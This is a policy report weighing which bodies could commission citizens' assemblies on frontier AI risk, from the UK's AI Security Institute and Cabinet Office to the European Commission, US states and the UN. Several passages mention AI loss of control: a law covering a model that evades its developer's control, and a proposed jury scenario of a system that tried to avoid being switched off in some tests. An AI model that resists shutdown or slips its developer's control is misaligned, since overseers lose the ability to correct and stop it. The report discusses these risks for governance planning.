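The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the clearest frontier-risk remit of any British public body. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists loss of control and AI help for people seeking biological or chemical weapons among the institute's first testing priorities. The list also includes present harms such as privacy intrusion and bias. The document suggests that AISI could build platforms to collect public input on risk assessment, so a mini-public would fit the institute's original purpose.

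AISI is part of a government department and has no statute of its own, so it avoids the legal limits that would stop the data protection regulator from holding a citizens' jury on loss of control. Ministers can pay for one if Parliament has approved the money. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the latest Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Climate Assembly UK cost a little over £500,000, about a thousandth of that sum.

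However, AISI makes few decisions itself. Its founding document states that it is not a regulator, does not certify systems as safe and is not responsible for their release. A mini-public that reported only to AISI would have weak docking, because AISI could do little more than pass on its conclusions.

The Cabinet Office, the department above AISI, is a better commissioner. In July 2026 the government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved AISI and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). A new AI Taskforce is in the same part of government, close to the prime minister. In November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI and said he would chair it.

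These bodies have several decisions to make:

- In October the government began looking at how to deal with loss-of-control risk through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules around it, and how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses.
- It also proposed a clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products, wherever in the world the companies are based, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.
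- Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. AISI is preparing proposals for international standards.

The Cabinet Office does less well on independence. AISI relies on companies to give it access to unreleased models voluntarily, and its founding document included plans for companies to second staff to it. A company might cooperate less if AISI published a mini-public's harsh conclusions about it. The Cabinet Office also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service, so it is responsible for studying the dangers of a technology that it is trying to persuade officials to use. A minister might therefore prefer to ask a mini-public how to make AI trustworthy rather than whether to allow a system at all.

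### The Sciencewise route

Sciencewise, which shared the cost of the NHS AI Lab's dialogue, could reduce this problem. A Cabinet Office team could apply to it with a policy question and an upcoming decision, and critics of the government could sit on the oversight group.

Sciencewise has helped inform a controversial law before. In 2012 it supported a public dialogue by Britain's fertility regulator on techniques that use a third person's genetic material to prevent some inherited diseases. Members of the public considered both whether to allow the treatment and how to regulate it. The regulator told the government it had found general support, and Parliament legalised the techniques in 2015.

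The route has two weaknesses for frontier risk. Sciencewise can't force a reluctant Cabinet Office to ask about loss of control, and its experienced advisers come from the small group of people who have run dialogues on data and health. The oversight group would need people who have tested frontier models, and others who think the risk is exaggerated.

### The conversation so far

Ministers have often called for a broad conversation on frontier AI, but they have mostly held it with organisations. Before the Bletchley summit, the government ran what it called an inclusive public dialogue. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes 24 events with business, charities, the media and researchers, organised with partners such as the Royal Society and the trade body techUK. Hundreds of people and organisations took part, but nothing in the description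 suggests that the organisers chose anyone by lot. Some attendees told the government that it should hear from the public.

The plans for 2026 are similar. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that officials will work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures. According to a transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham told senior MPs on 30 November that he wanted to start "a new conversation about AI". The conversations he then mentioned were with AI companies, AISI and other leaders.

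The University of Edinburgh's report on its one-day stakeholder event called for the UK government to set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. It cited a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. That suggests people want influence, though they may not want to spend several weekends at an assembly to get it.

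### Parliaments

Parliaments have no fixed remit that would exclude frontier risk, and they are usually more independent of AI developers than research institutes are. Committees of MPs commissioned Climate Assembly UK, a long deliberation on a difficult subject, but such committees may have little money for this work. The House of Commons contributed £120,000, and two charitable foundations gave £200,000 each. Germany's federal parliament, by contrast, paid for its 2023 assembly on nutrition from its own budget.

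Parliament had already put the net zero target into law, so Climate Assembly UK's members did not decide how much climate change to accept. Britain has no equivalent target for frontier risk. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* identified ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements, the first of which was the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. A mini-public on frontier risk could therefore help to set the target.

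The committee concluded that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research and academic institutions. An elected government should make the final decision, but the committee's summary doesn't propose a way for the public to inform that decision. MPs might reasonably see representing the public as their job, and they already receive letters and hold public meetings. But constituents who write to an MP about AI are unlikely to resemble the population, and few will have heard the evidence from several sides.

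Another committee's report shows that remit can influence the choice of subject even within one parliament. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published two months earlier by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, concentrates on equality, privacy and redress for people whom AI systems harm. This fits the claim about commissioners. The business committee fits it less well. It examines the business and science department, yet it wrote extensively about frontier risk and about AISI, which by then belonged to the Cabinet Office. Committees evidently have some freedom to follow their members' interests.

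The committee can't put a mini-public's conclusions into effect, but it can include them in a report, to which the government normally has two months to respond. The committee has also asked for evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety in 2027. If it commissioned a mini-public for that inquiry and reported the conclusions, ministers would have to say which ones they accepted.

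The evidence test is harder for committees to meet. They can publish most of what witnesses tell them, and *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a Commons library briefing, already introduces the public to the risks and to experts' disagreements about them. But most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, where a committee has no practical power to demand documents. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

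### The European Commission

The European Commission has more legal power over frontier AI than any British body. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding information, testing models, fining developers and, if necessary, ordering them to withdraw a model from the EU market.

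A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply. Its safety chapter covers loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that signs this chapter must write down its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Companies therefore make the first judgement about acceptable risk, and the AI Office examines it. When the Commission next revises the code, it could ask a mini-public what those criteria should be.

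The European Commission already has experience of running a citizens' panel on an alarming subject. In spring 2026 it brought together 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states to discuss how Europe should prepare for crises such as pandemics, climate disasters and geopolitical conflict. The panel met over three weekends, two in Brussels and one online, according to the Commission's *Building a resilient Europe*. The Commission's communications department was the client, according to nexus, the German contractor that organised the panel with partners from Denmark, Spain and Switzerland.

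The panel considered how to empower Europeans and prepare them better for crises, and how to make the EU's preparedness strategy inclusive, effective and responsive to people's needs. Its 20 recommendations included sending officials door to door with advice on how to manage for 72 hours without help, and making sure that older and disabled people received it. Members also proposed a standard set of signs and sounds to help people find important places in an emergency anywhere in the EU.

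The panel is good evidence that lay people can discuss disasters and produce practical advice, but weaker evidence that the Commission would let them judge frontier risk. Its two questions treated the strategy as settled and were mainly about what citizens and public services should do in a crisis. Neither covered which risks Europe should refuse to run or what powers officials should have during an emergency. The recommendations were in six areas, including communication, education and self-sufficiency, and none of the six was about limits on governments or companies.

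The panel's link to policy was also fairly loose. The European Commission's *Commission receives 20 citizens' recommendations to strengthen emergency preparedness in the EU* (2026) says that members gave their proposals to the head of the civil protection department and that these will feed into the strategy's implementation. This gives the proposals a real route into policy, but leaves the Commission free to choose the easy ones. The same arrangement could work for AI, with the communications department running the panel and the AI Office replying to each recommendation.

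A citizens' forum in Austria has discussed the country's security strategy as well, so lay deliberation on security isn't confined to Brussels.

The Commission depends on developers less than AISI does, because the law gives it access to information. But it wants a stronger European AI industry, and it might rely heavily on its own staff for evidence, as it did with the virtual worlds panel. It gets separate advice on values from its Ethics Advice Mechanism, which issued *The next phase of artificial intelligence* in November 2026. Officials who already have such advice may see less need for a mini-public, though ethics specialists, like engineers, don't represent the public.

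### California and New York

Two American states have laws on frontier risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve something on a short list, which includes expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that evades its developer's control. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and follow them.

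California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious safety incidents from developers and the public. From 2027 it must publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, after considering the opinions of academics, industry and other stakeholders. A mini-public could contribute to this review, but the technical thresholds aren't a good subject for it. The law's figure of 50 deaths or injuries would be a better subject, since lawmakers could have chosen 5 or 500.

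California has some experience of asking residents about emergencies. In 2025 it launched an online programme, Engaged California, whose first subject was recovery from the Los Angeles fires. People volunteered to take part, so the programme isn't a mini-public, but the state could add a lottery to select participants.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services. Developers will have 72 hours to report serious incidents to the office. A mini-public could inform the rules and annual reports the office will have to write, but its first staff will probably be too busy to organise one.

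Neither law provides for a mini-public or sets money aside for one. A state agency would have to find the money in its general budget and justify the spending under its broader duties. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, so members might have to rely on the anonymous summaries. They could then learn that an incident happened but not which model was involved. The federal government could also interfere, since the Trump administration has challenged states' power to regulate AI.

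### Federal bodies in the United States

Federal agencies have sponsored lay deliberation on a potential global catastrophe before. In 2014 NASA funded one-day forums in Phoenix and Boston, where about 180 people discussed how to detect asteroids and what to do about one heading for Earth. Arizona State University and its partners organised the forums and chose participants for diversity. Like frontier risk, asteroid impacts are an unfamiliar danger with few experts, and a mistake could affect everyone. However, companies don't profit from creating the asteroid risk, and NASA could publish the evidence without anyone's permission.

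The AI task force that President Trump announced in October 2026 would find this much harder. The director of national intelligence leads it, so it should have excellent evidence but may be able to disclose little of it. Its powers, budget and decisions remain unclear. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is more open. It tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but like AISI it relies on agreements with developers.

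American law also makes a federal mini-public slower to set up. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, an outside group that gives an agency collective advice may need a charter, balanced membership and open meetings. An agency also usually needs clearance from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more members of the public, and this requirement could cover a recruitment survey. NASA's use of a university shows that these rules need not prevent a federal agency from commissioning a mini-public.

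Congress has wider powers and could legislate for a mini-public. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposes a bipartisan commission to work out how the government should respond to public alarm and to companies' warnings. She compares it with the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such a commission would consist of prominent people, but Congress could instruct it to convene a citizens' assembly and respond to its recommendations. Baird describes Congress and the president as far from consensus on the government's role. This disagreement gives a commission useful work to do, but it may also prevent Congress from creating one.

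### One question and its decision

The Cabinet Office could ask participants, "When tests suggest that people might be unable to stop or correct a new AI system, under what conditions, if any, should the government allow its use in the UK?"

The words "if any" let members conclude that no conditions would be enough. The NHS AI Lab's question about how to grant access to data did not allow for that answer. The "if any" question also concerns something the government can influence, because it has more control over a system's use in Britain than over its development in California or Beijing.

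Members could begin with imaginary cases, as the 2019 juries on explaining AI decisions did. One could describe a system that tried to avoid being switched off in 3 of 10,000 tests, and that its developer has since retrained. Another could describe a system in which testers found nothing wrong but had only a week to look. Each system would help hospitals find new treatments. The organisers could then raise the number of failures, or shrink the medical benefit, and see whether members changed their minds.

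Their answers could inform specific decisions:

- The conditions they set would help ministers define acceptable risk, which the business committee identified as the first gap.
- If members concluded that some systems should stay off the market, ministers would have to decide whether to seek the power to stop a release, another of the committee's ten gaps.
- What members wanted companies to prove could go into the standards that Britain discusses with other G20 countries.

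AISI would still have to decide whether a particular system met the conditions. The Cabinet committee could tie the deliberation more closely to government decisions by promising, before the first session, to publish a written reply to each conclusion.

A supporter of a complete ban might consider this question too narrow. In September 2026 the government said it wouldn't back a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI but was exploring more targeted measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). It would therefore have been unlikely to respond favourably to a mini-public on the ban. But if a government asks only about options it already likes, it does what critics accuse commissioners of doing. The House of Commons could ask the broader question itself. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, prefers an assembly independent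 of both governments and AI labs, which would need an international body or private funder.

### Secrecy

Members of a mini-public can't examine everything that AISI knows. Details of how a model helped a tester design a pathogen could help a terrorist too, and companies want to protect their trade secrets. AISI also works closely with the national security community, including the defence ministry's science laboratory, according to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website.

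The usual reply is that people can judge whether a risk is acceptable without learning how to cause it. They need to know roughly how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how far specialists disagree. Governments can publish this information. For example, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and his office released the letter the next day. The institute warned that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, and said it remained highly uncertain about this. Similarly, the CETaS panel discussed how intelligence agencies process data, even though much of the detail is secret.

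This reply works well for setting limits in advance but less well for reviewing an incident, where the secret details may show who was at fault. English courts occasionally let jurors hear sensitive evidence in private. A review panel could do the same, but its members would struggle to explain their conclusions to everyone else. In such cases it would be better for specialists with security clearance to establish the facts and publish a summary for the panel to use.

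### Speed

A mini-public may take longer to prepare than a company takes to release its next model. The preparedness panel's contractor worked on it from January to June 2026. A British panel that needed 12 weeks of preparation and met over the average 6.6 weeks would take more than four months. If commissioned at the start of January 2027, it could finish in mid-May, in time to inform the later part of Britain's G20 year but too late for decisions ministers make before Easter.

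Questions about types of behaviour stay relevant longer than questions about particular models. A rule for systems that resist being switched off would still be useful after the model that prompted it was obsolete. A standing assembly like the one proposed in Edinburgh would also save recruitment time, though its members might come to rely on the officials who support them, as the permanent citizens' council in Ostbelgien did. Neither approach helps in an emergency that unfolds over hours. The government would need limits it had agreed beforehand.

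### Public alarm

Ministers may worry that a panel on losing control of AI would frighten people. On 1 October 2026 the AI minister complained of too much "doomerism" at Westminster and asked for a middle ground, according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). In November, Burnham was also careful to say he didn't want to alarm anybody.

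But Burnham said this while warning that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, and his office published the warning. After that, a few dozen people discussing the subject with specialists would add little to public anxiety. Members might well become more worried, as participants did in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments after reading headlines about catastrophe. Whether that counts against holding the panel depends on whether the worry is justified, and a panel that hears from both sceptics and worried scientists can judge that better than newspaper readers can. After three weekends on disasters, the preparedness panel's members asked the authorities to tell the public more about such events.

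### The candidates compared

The table applies the five tests to the main candidates. "Partly" means the body would need help from another institution or a change in its usual practice.

| Candidate | Frontier-risk remit | Can spend on engagement | Decision to inform | Independent of developers | Evidence it can disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute alone | Yes | Yes | Partly; it advises others | Partly; access is voluntary | Partly; some is secret |
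| UK Cabinet Office, with Sciencewise | Yes | Yes | Yes; the cyber bill and G20 standards | Partly; it also promotes AI | Partly; some is secret |
| Committee of MPs | Yes, if members choose the subject | Partly; charities paid most of the cost in 2020 | Partly; it can obtain a government reply | Yes | Partly; it can publish what it receives |
| European Commission and AI Office | Yes, in the AI Act | Yes | Yes; the code of practice and enforcement | Mostly; the law gives it access | Partly; company data is confidential |
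| California's emergency and technology agencies | Yes, in SB 53 | Probably, but with no set budget | Partly; they recommend changes to lawmakers | Mostly, though developers supply the reports | Partly; anonymous summaries |
| New York's new AI office | Yes, in the RAISE Act | Probably, but with no set budget | Yes; rules under the Act | Mostly, though developers supply the reports | Unclear until it begins work |
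| US federal task force | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably very little |
| US Congress, through a commission | Yes, if Congress creates one | Yes, if Congress funds it | Yes; federal law | Depends on its members | Partly; some is secret |

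## International bodies, foundations and AI companies as commissioners

A foundation could pay for a mini-public on frontier risk within months, but nobody would have to respond to its conclusions. An AI company could act on the conclusions, but some of them would cost it money. The United Nations (UN) has a new forum that could hear from a worldwide assembly, but its member states show no sign of asking for one. The most promising arrangements therefore have one body pay, another set the question, and a third promise a reply.

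### An assembly on the pace of frontier AI

In September 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Eleven days earlier, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had called for AI models to improve more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and both promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access their employees have.

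Landemore and Tang argue that this agreement won't stop the race, because no company can be sure the others will slow down too. The American and Chinese governments have the same problem with each other. The two problems are linked, because American companies and officials use the fear of losing to China as their main argument against binding rules.

Game theorists call this kind of problem a stag hunt, after a parable of Rousseau's. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Each hunter would rather have a share of the stag, and takes the hare only if he stops trusting the others to stay. For an AI company, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

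An example with invented numbers shows how much trust this requires. Two companies each decide whether to slow down or race, and the table gives the value of each outcome to the first company.

| First company's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If the first company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 4*p* from slowing down and 3 from racing. It should slow down only if *p* is above 75%. With four rivals who decide independently and must all slow down, each would have to be about 93% likely to do so. Fairly small doubts can therefore sustain a race that every company would prefer to end.

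The argument holds only if a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead. If racing against a rival that had slowed down were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Proof that the rival had slowed down wouldn't help then. Companies that think the danger is exaggerated, or governments that expect lasting power from being first, may well see the race this way.

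Landemore and Tang say that those who do want to slow down need a way to verify what others are doing and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators could do some of the verification. But the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company has limited reason to trust their reports, and a rival government has even less. An assembly chosen from the world's population would have no such tie to a company.

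The members still couldn't tell from a company's computer records whether it had broken its promise. They would have to rely on evaluators for that, so they would be more useful for deciding the thresholds and how independent an evaluator must be. Independence from governments would also be hard to achieve. The Chinese government could decide who may recruit participants in China, and American officials might doubt that those participants could speak freely.

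The proposal also rules out AI companies and national governments, the organisations with the most money and power, because having them run the assembly would weaken its claim to independence. A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore had called the UN the natural convener of a final global assembly and wanted public authorities to supply funding, official standing and a commitment to act. But she also appealed to Amodei, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to put resources into the earlier stages. Company money for those stages would be hard to reconcile with the independence that she and Tang asked for in September.

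### The United Nations forum

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to inform it. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

Governments have agreed on little of substance so far. The two ambassadors who chaired the first Dialogue published a summary in September identifying four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the first two as AI's promise for development and the persistent gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. The chairs also acknowledged that views still differed on the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance.

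The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) sets out the next steps. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They must also lead talks between governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities. These will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's agreement on digital technology.

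If the UN commissioned a mini-public through this process, governments with very different aims would probably have to accept the question put to it. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes how hard it is to get all countries beyond the lowest common denominator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis of the statements made in Geneva, indicates where that denominator lies. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, while the statement from the Group of 77 developing countries and China didn't mention human rights. Access to AI, which fits the UN's work on development, was the only recurring theme that looked likely to produce commitments. The statements contained very little about a forum that could stop AI development from becoming a risk to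 peace or security.

An assembly commissioned by the UN would be more likely to discuss how to share AI's benefits than how to keep control of AI. That would be a reasonable choice, since most UN members have little computing power. National regulators similarly choose subjects that match their responsibilities. But the UN's responsibilities include international peace and security, so the obstacle to an assembly on frontier risk is political, not legal.

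In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions ask for bans or moratoria on several kinds of AI, including biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, and systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The scientific panel could help provide an assembly with evidence. Its 40 independent experts completed their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and the panel must present its findings at every Dialogue. Assembly members could question these experts instead of relying on one government or company for a briefing. However, the panel does not appear to have the power to demand companies' unpublished test results.

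### The Citizens' Track campaign

The Citizens' Track campaign wants to give public deliberation a permanent place in international AI governance. Its white paper, published as the Dialogue opened, came from people at Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the University of Sheffield and the Iswe Foundation. According to Davies in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the campaign asks leaders to create docking points for evidence from public deliberations, funders to pay for both local assemblies and the organisations that connect them to global forums, and practitioners to share evidence and teaching materials.

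In the campaign's submission to the UN, *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Davies (2026) asks the Dialogue to identify questions that need wider deliberation and to invite assemblies around the world to report back in 2027. Davies also proposes a later transnational assembly, which would contribute to the agenda and have a slot on the main programme, and a standing mechanism to track how the Dialogue had used the public's conclusions.

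A global assembly linked to the COP30 climate conference offers a precedent. It brought together 100 people chosen by lot, who spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject. Its organisers developed it with the government of Brazil, the conference host. So a host country can give an assembly some official standing without first persuading every other government, though Davies doesn't identify a decision that the assembly changed.

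No announced plan for the second Dialogue appears to include a citizens' assembly or a way for one to feed into the Dialogue. Most work on the Citizens' Track has taken place on the margins of the UN process. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* describes a meeting after the Dialogue where participants helped design the track. Only 19 of the 180 attendees were government representatives.

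The second Dialogue begins about 22 weeks after the start of December. A mini-public usually takes nearly 19 weeks, so one commissioned immediately could only just report in time. An international one would also need translation, and visas if it met in person, so it would probably report too late.

In its submission, the campaign chose four priorities: capacity-building, the social and economic effects of AI, compatibility between countries' rules, and transparency and oversight. Human oversight is relevant to loss of control, but none of the four is mainly about frontier risk. If the UN adopted the Citizens' Track as proposed, the public would gain a say in global AI governance, but someone would still have to add frontier risk to the agenda.

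### A standing commissioner and what it might cost

Most mini-publics on AI are one-off projects, so organisers have to find money, write materials and recruit witnesses from scratch each time. A standing body could keep the materials and expertise and commission deliberations from organisations in different countries. It could also choose a question first and look for an institution willing to reply, instead of waiting for a regulator to propose a question.

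Connected by Data's planned Citizens' Track Delivery Unit comes closest to this idea. Connected by Data (2026) describes it as a start-up that would build the networks and infrastructure for large-scale public engagement. The organisation was looking for a fiscal host (an established body to hold the unit's money) and wanted hundreds of community assemblies to contribute to the next Dialogue. The unit would mainly support assemblies that others convened, but with its own budget it could also commission them.

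At the end of July 2026 the campaign had no dedicated budget for these next steps. The costs of past British exercises allow a rough estimate of what a standing commissioner would need, though these are not the campaign's figures:

- Four assemblies a year at the price of Climate Assembly UK would come to more than £2 million before the body paid its own staff.
- If 300 community assemblies each paid 30 people £60 for one session, the rate in the NHS AI Lab's dialogue, the payments alone would come to £540,000.

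Unpaid community assemblies would be much cheaper, but they would tend to attract people with spare time and an existing interest in AI. They can still be useful. In 2025 England's education ministry commissioned classroom discussions of generative AI, and teachers used a common toolkit for them. More than 1,000 students took part over six weeks, and Davies credits the project with changes to government standards. The ministry already had a network of schools and a decision to make, and the Citizens' Track would have to find equivalents.

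### Would safety-minded funders tilt the agenda?

Foundations are free to ask about frontier risk, and some have strong opinions about it. If Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research, paid for a jury on loss of control, critics could say it had bought alarming conclusions. It could sway the results without telling jurors what to think, by choosing a question that assumed the danger was real, favouring witnesses who shared its fears, or funding ten juries and publicising the three most worried.

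The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Druckman and Nelson partly support this concern. A jury that heard only from worried scientists would probably become more worried, and its conclusions would be poor evidence of what people think after hearing both sides.

This supports careful design more than it supports refusing the money. Two foundations paid about three-quarters of the cost of Climate Assembly UK, but committees of MPs chose the topics. Refusing money from anyone with an opinion about frontier risk would also leave the choice of subjects to existing commissioners, and none of the twelve in the count asked about that risk.

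Pooling money from several foundations would make it harder for one of them to get its way by threatening to withdraw, but it would do little about a view they all shared. A pool of only safety-minded funders would still be open to the original objection, so it should include foundations that care more about jobs, civil rights or the benefits of scientific progress.

An independent group could set the question after the funders have committed their money. The group could include former mini-public members, chosen by lot, and specialists who disagree about how serious frontier risk is. Ostbelgien's permanent citizens' council shows how such a group can come to depend on its staff, so the group should be able to choose its own advisers.

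Organisers should also publish the list of witnesses before the first session, so that critics can object while there is still time to add somebody. The list would be more informative if it included people who declined and people the organisers considered and rejected. Organisers should publish the briefing materials as well, because the list wouldn't reveal whether those were slanted.

These safeguards protect the process, but the foundation would still need a partner to act on the result, such as a parliamentary committee that promised to reply. The partner would probably want some say over the question in return, and a more powerful partner would have more influence over it.

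### Company limits and the public's question

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

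A mini-public could consider what a company should have to prove before it passes a limit, and who should decide whether the company has proved it. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends assemblies for such judgements about acceptable risk. Lay people would have no good basis, however, for choosing a perplexity score.

In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits and people's agency. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. But the poll doesn't show how long a delay people would accept, or what they would give up for it. A mini-public could consider those questions, for example by discussing whether a lower chance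 of disaster is worth a longer wait for a medical treatment.

If OpenAI commissioned that mini-public, it would have a conflict of interest, because a strict answer could delay its own products. If it were about to reach a limit, it would benefit from easy conditions for passing it, but if it had fallen behind its competitors, it might prefer a strict limit that stopped the leader. OpenAI would also hold many of the test results that members needed, and could show them only the reassuring ones.

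One advantage companies have is that they can act on the result without waiting for a law. Meta and Anthropic have asked the public how chatbots should behave, but neither exercise covered whether to build a more powerful model. A company could also accept a mini-public's advice on safeguards and abandon it a year later, when a competitor caught up.

Landemore's August plan would give the companies an even larger role. She would have preferred assemblies in as many countries as possible, leading to a global one, but thinks there may not be time. AI companies can reach people faster than anyone else, and ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June. The companies would first use their models to ask users what they want AI to do and what it should never be allowed to do, and to draft a set of principles within months. Participants would improve the draft through online discussions, and citizens'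 assemblies could later amend or replace it.

Those opening questions are broader than almost any that regulators have asked, and they allow people to raise frontier risk. But the companies' own models would summarise the answers. Landemore accepts that these models often express more extreme values than the average person and understate the variety of human opinion. She suggests using several models, so that their disagreements are recorded, and relying on human deliberation to correct them later. Comparing several models could expose one company's bias, but it would be less likely to expose an interest that all the companies share, such as continuing to build more powerful systems.

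### Industry money without industry control

AI companies could pay for mini-publics without commissioning them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already creating a jointly funded body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate safety testing and incident reports. They say they have modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokers' self-regulatory body. Austin points out that a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises the brokers' body, while the AI companies' body has no such supervisor.

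If the new authority commissioned a mini-public, the companies would still be paying by choice. If three companies contributed equally and one left because it disliked a question, the authority would lose a third of its income, and its staff would have good reason to choose a safer question next time.

A compulsory levy would remove this threat. The law would fix the charge, a public authority would collect it, and a separate body would choose the questions and contractors. Britain's data protection regulator gets most of its income for this work from fees paid by the organisations it oversees, so an industry can fund a body without controlling it. But the arrangement would fail if the companies could choose the body's board.

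If the levy were a share of each company's AI revenue, the body's income would grow with the industry, and a mini-public that recommended a halt to AI development would also be recommending a cut in its commissioner's income. A fixed annual charge would reduce that problem, though companies could still lobby to lower it.

Even a well-designed levy would leave the commissioner dependent on companies for evidence. The commissioner would also need the legal power to demand test results, or a partner with that power, such as the European Commission's AI Office. Otherwise companies could still decide how much the members learned about the risk, even though they no longer controlled the money.
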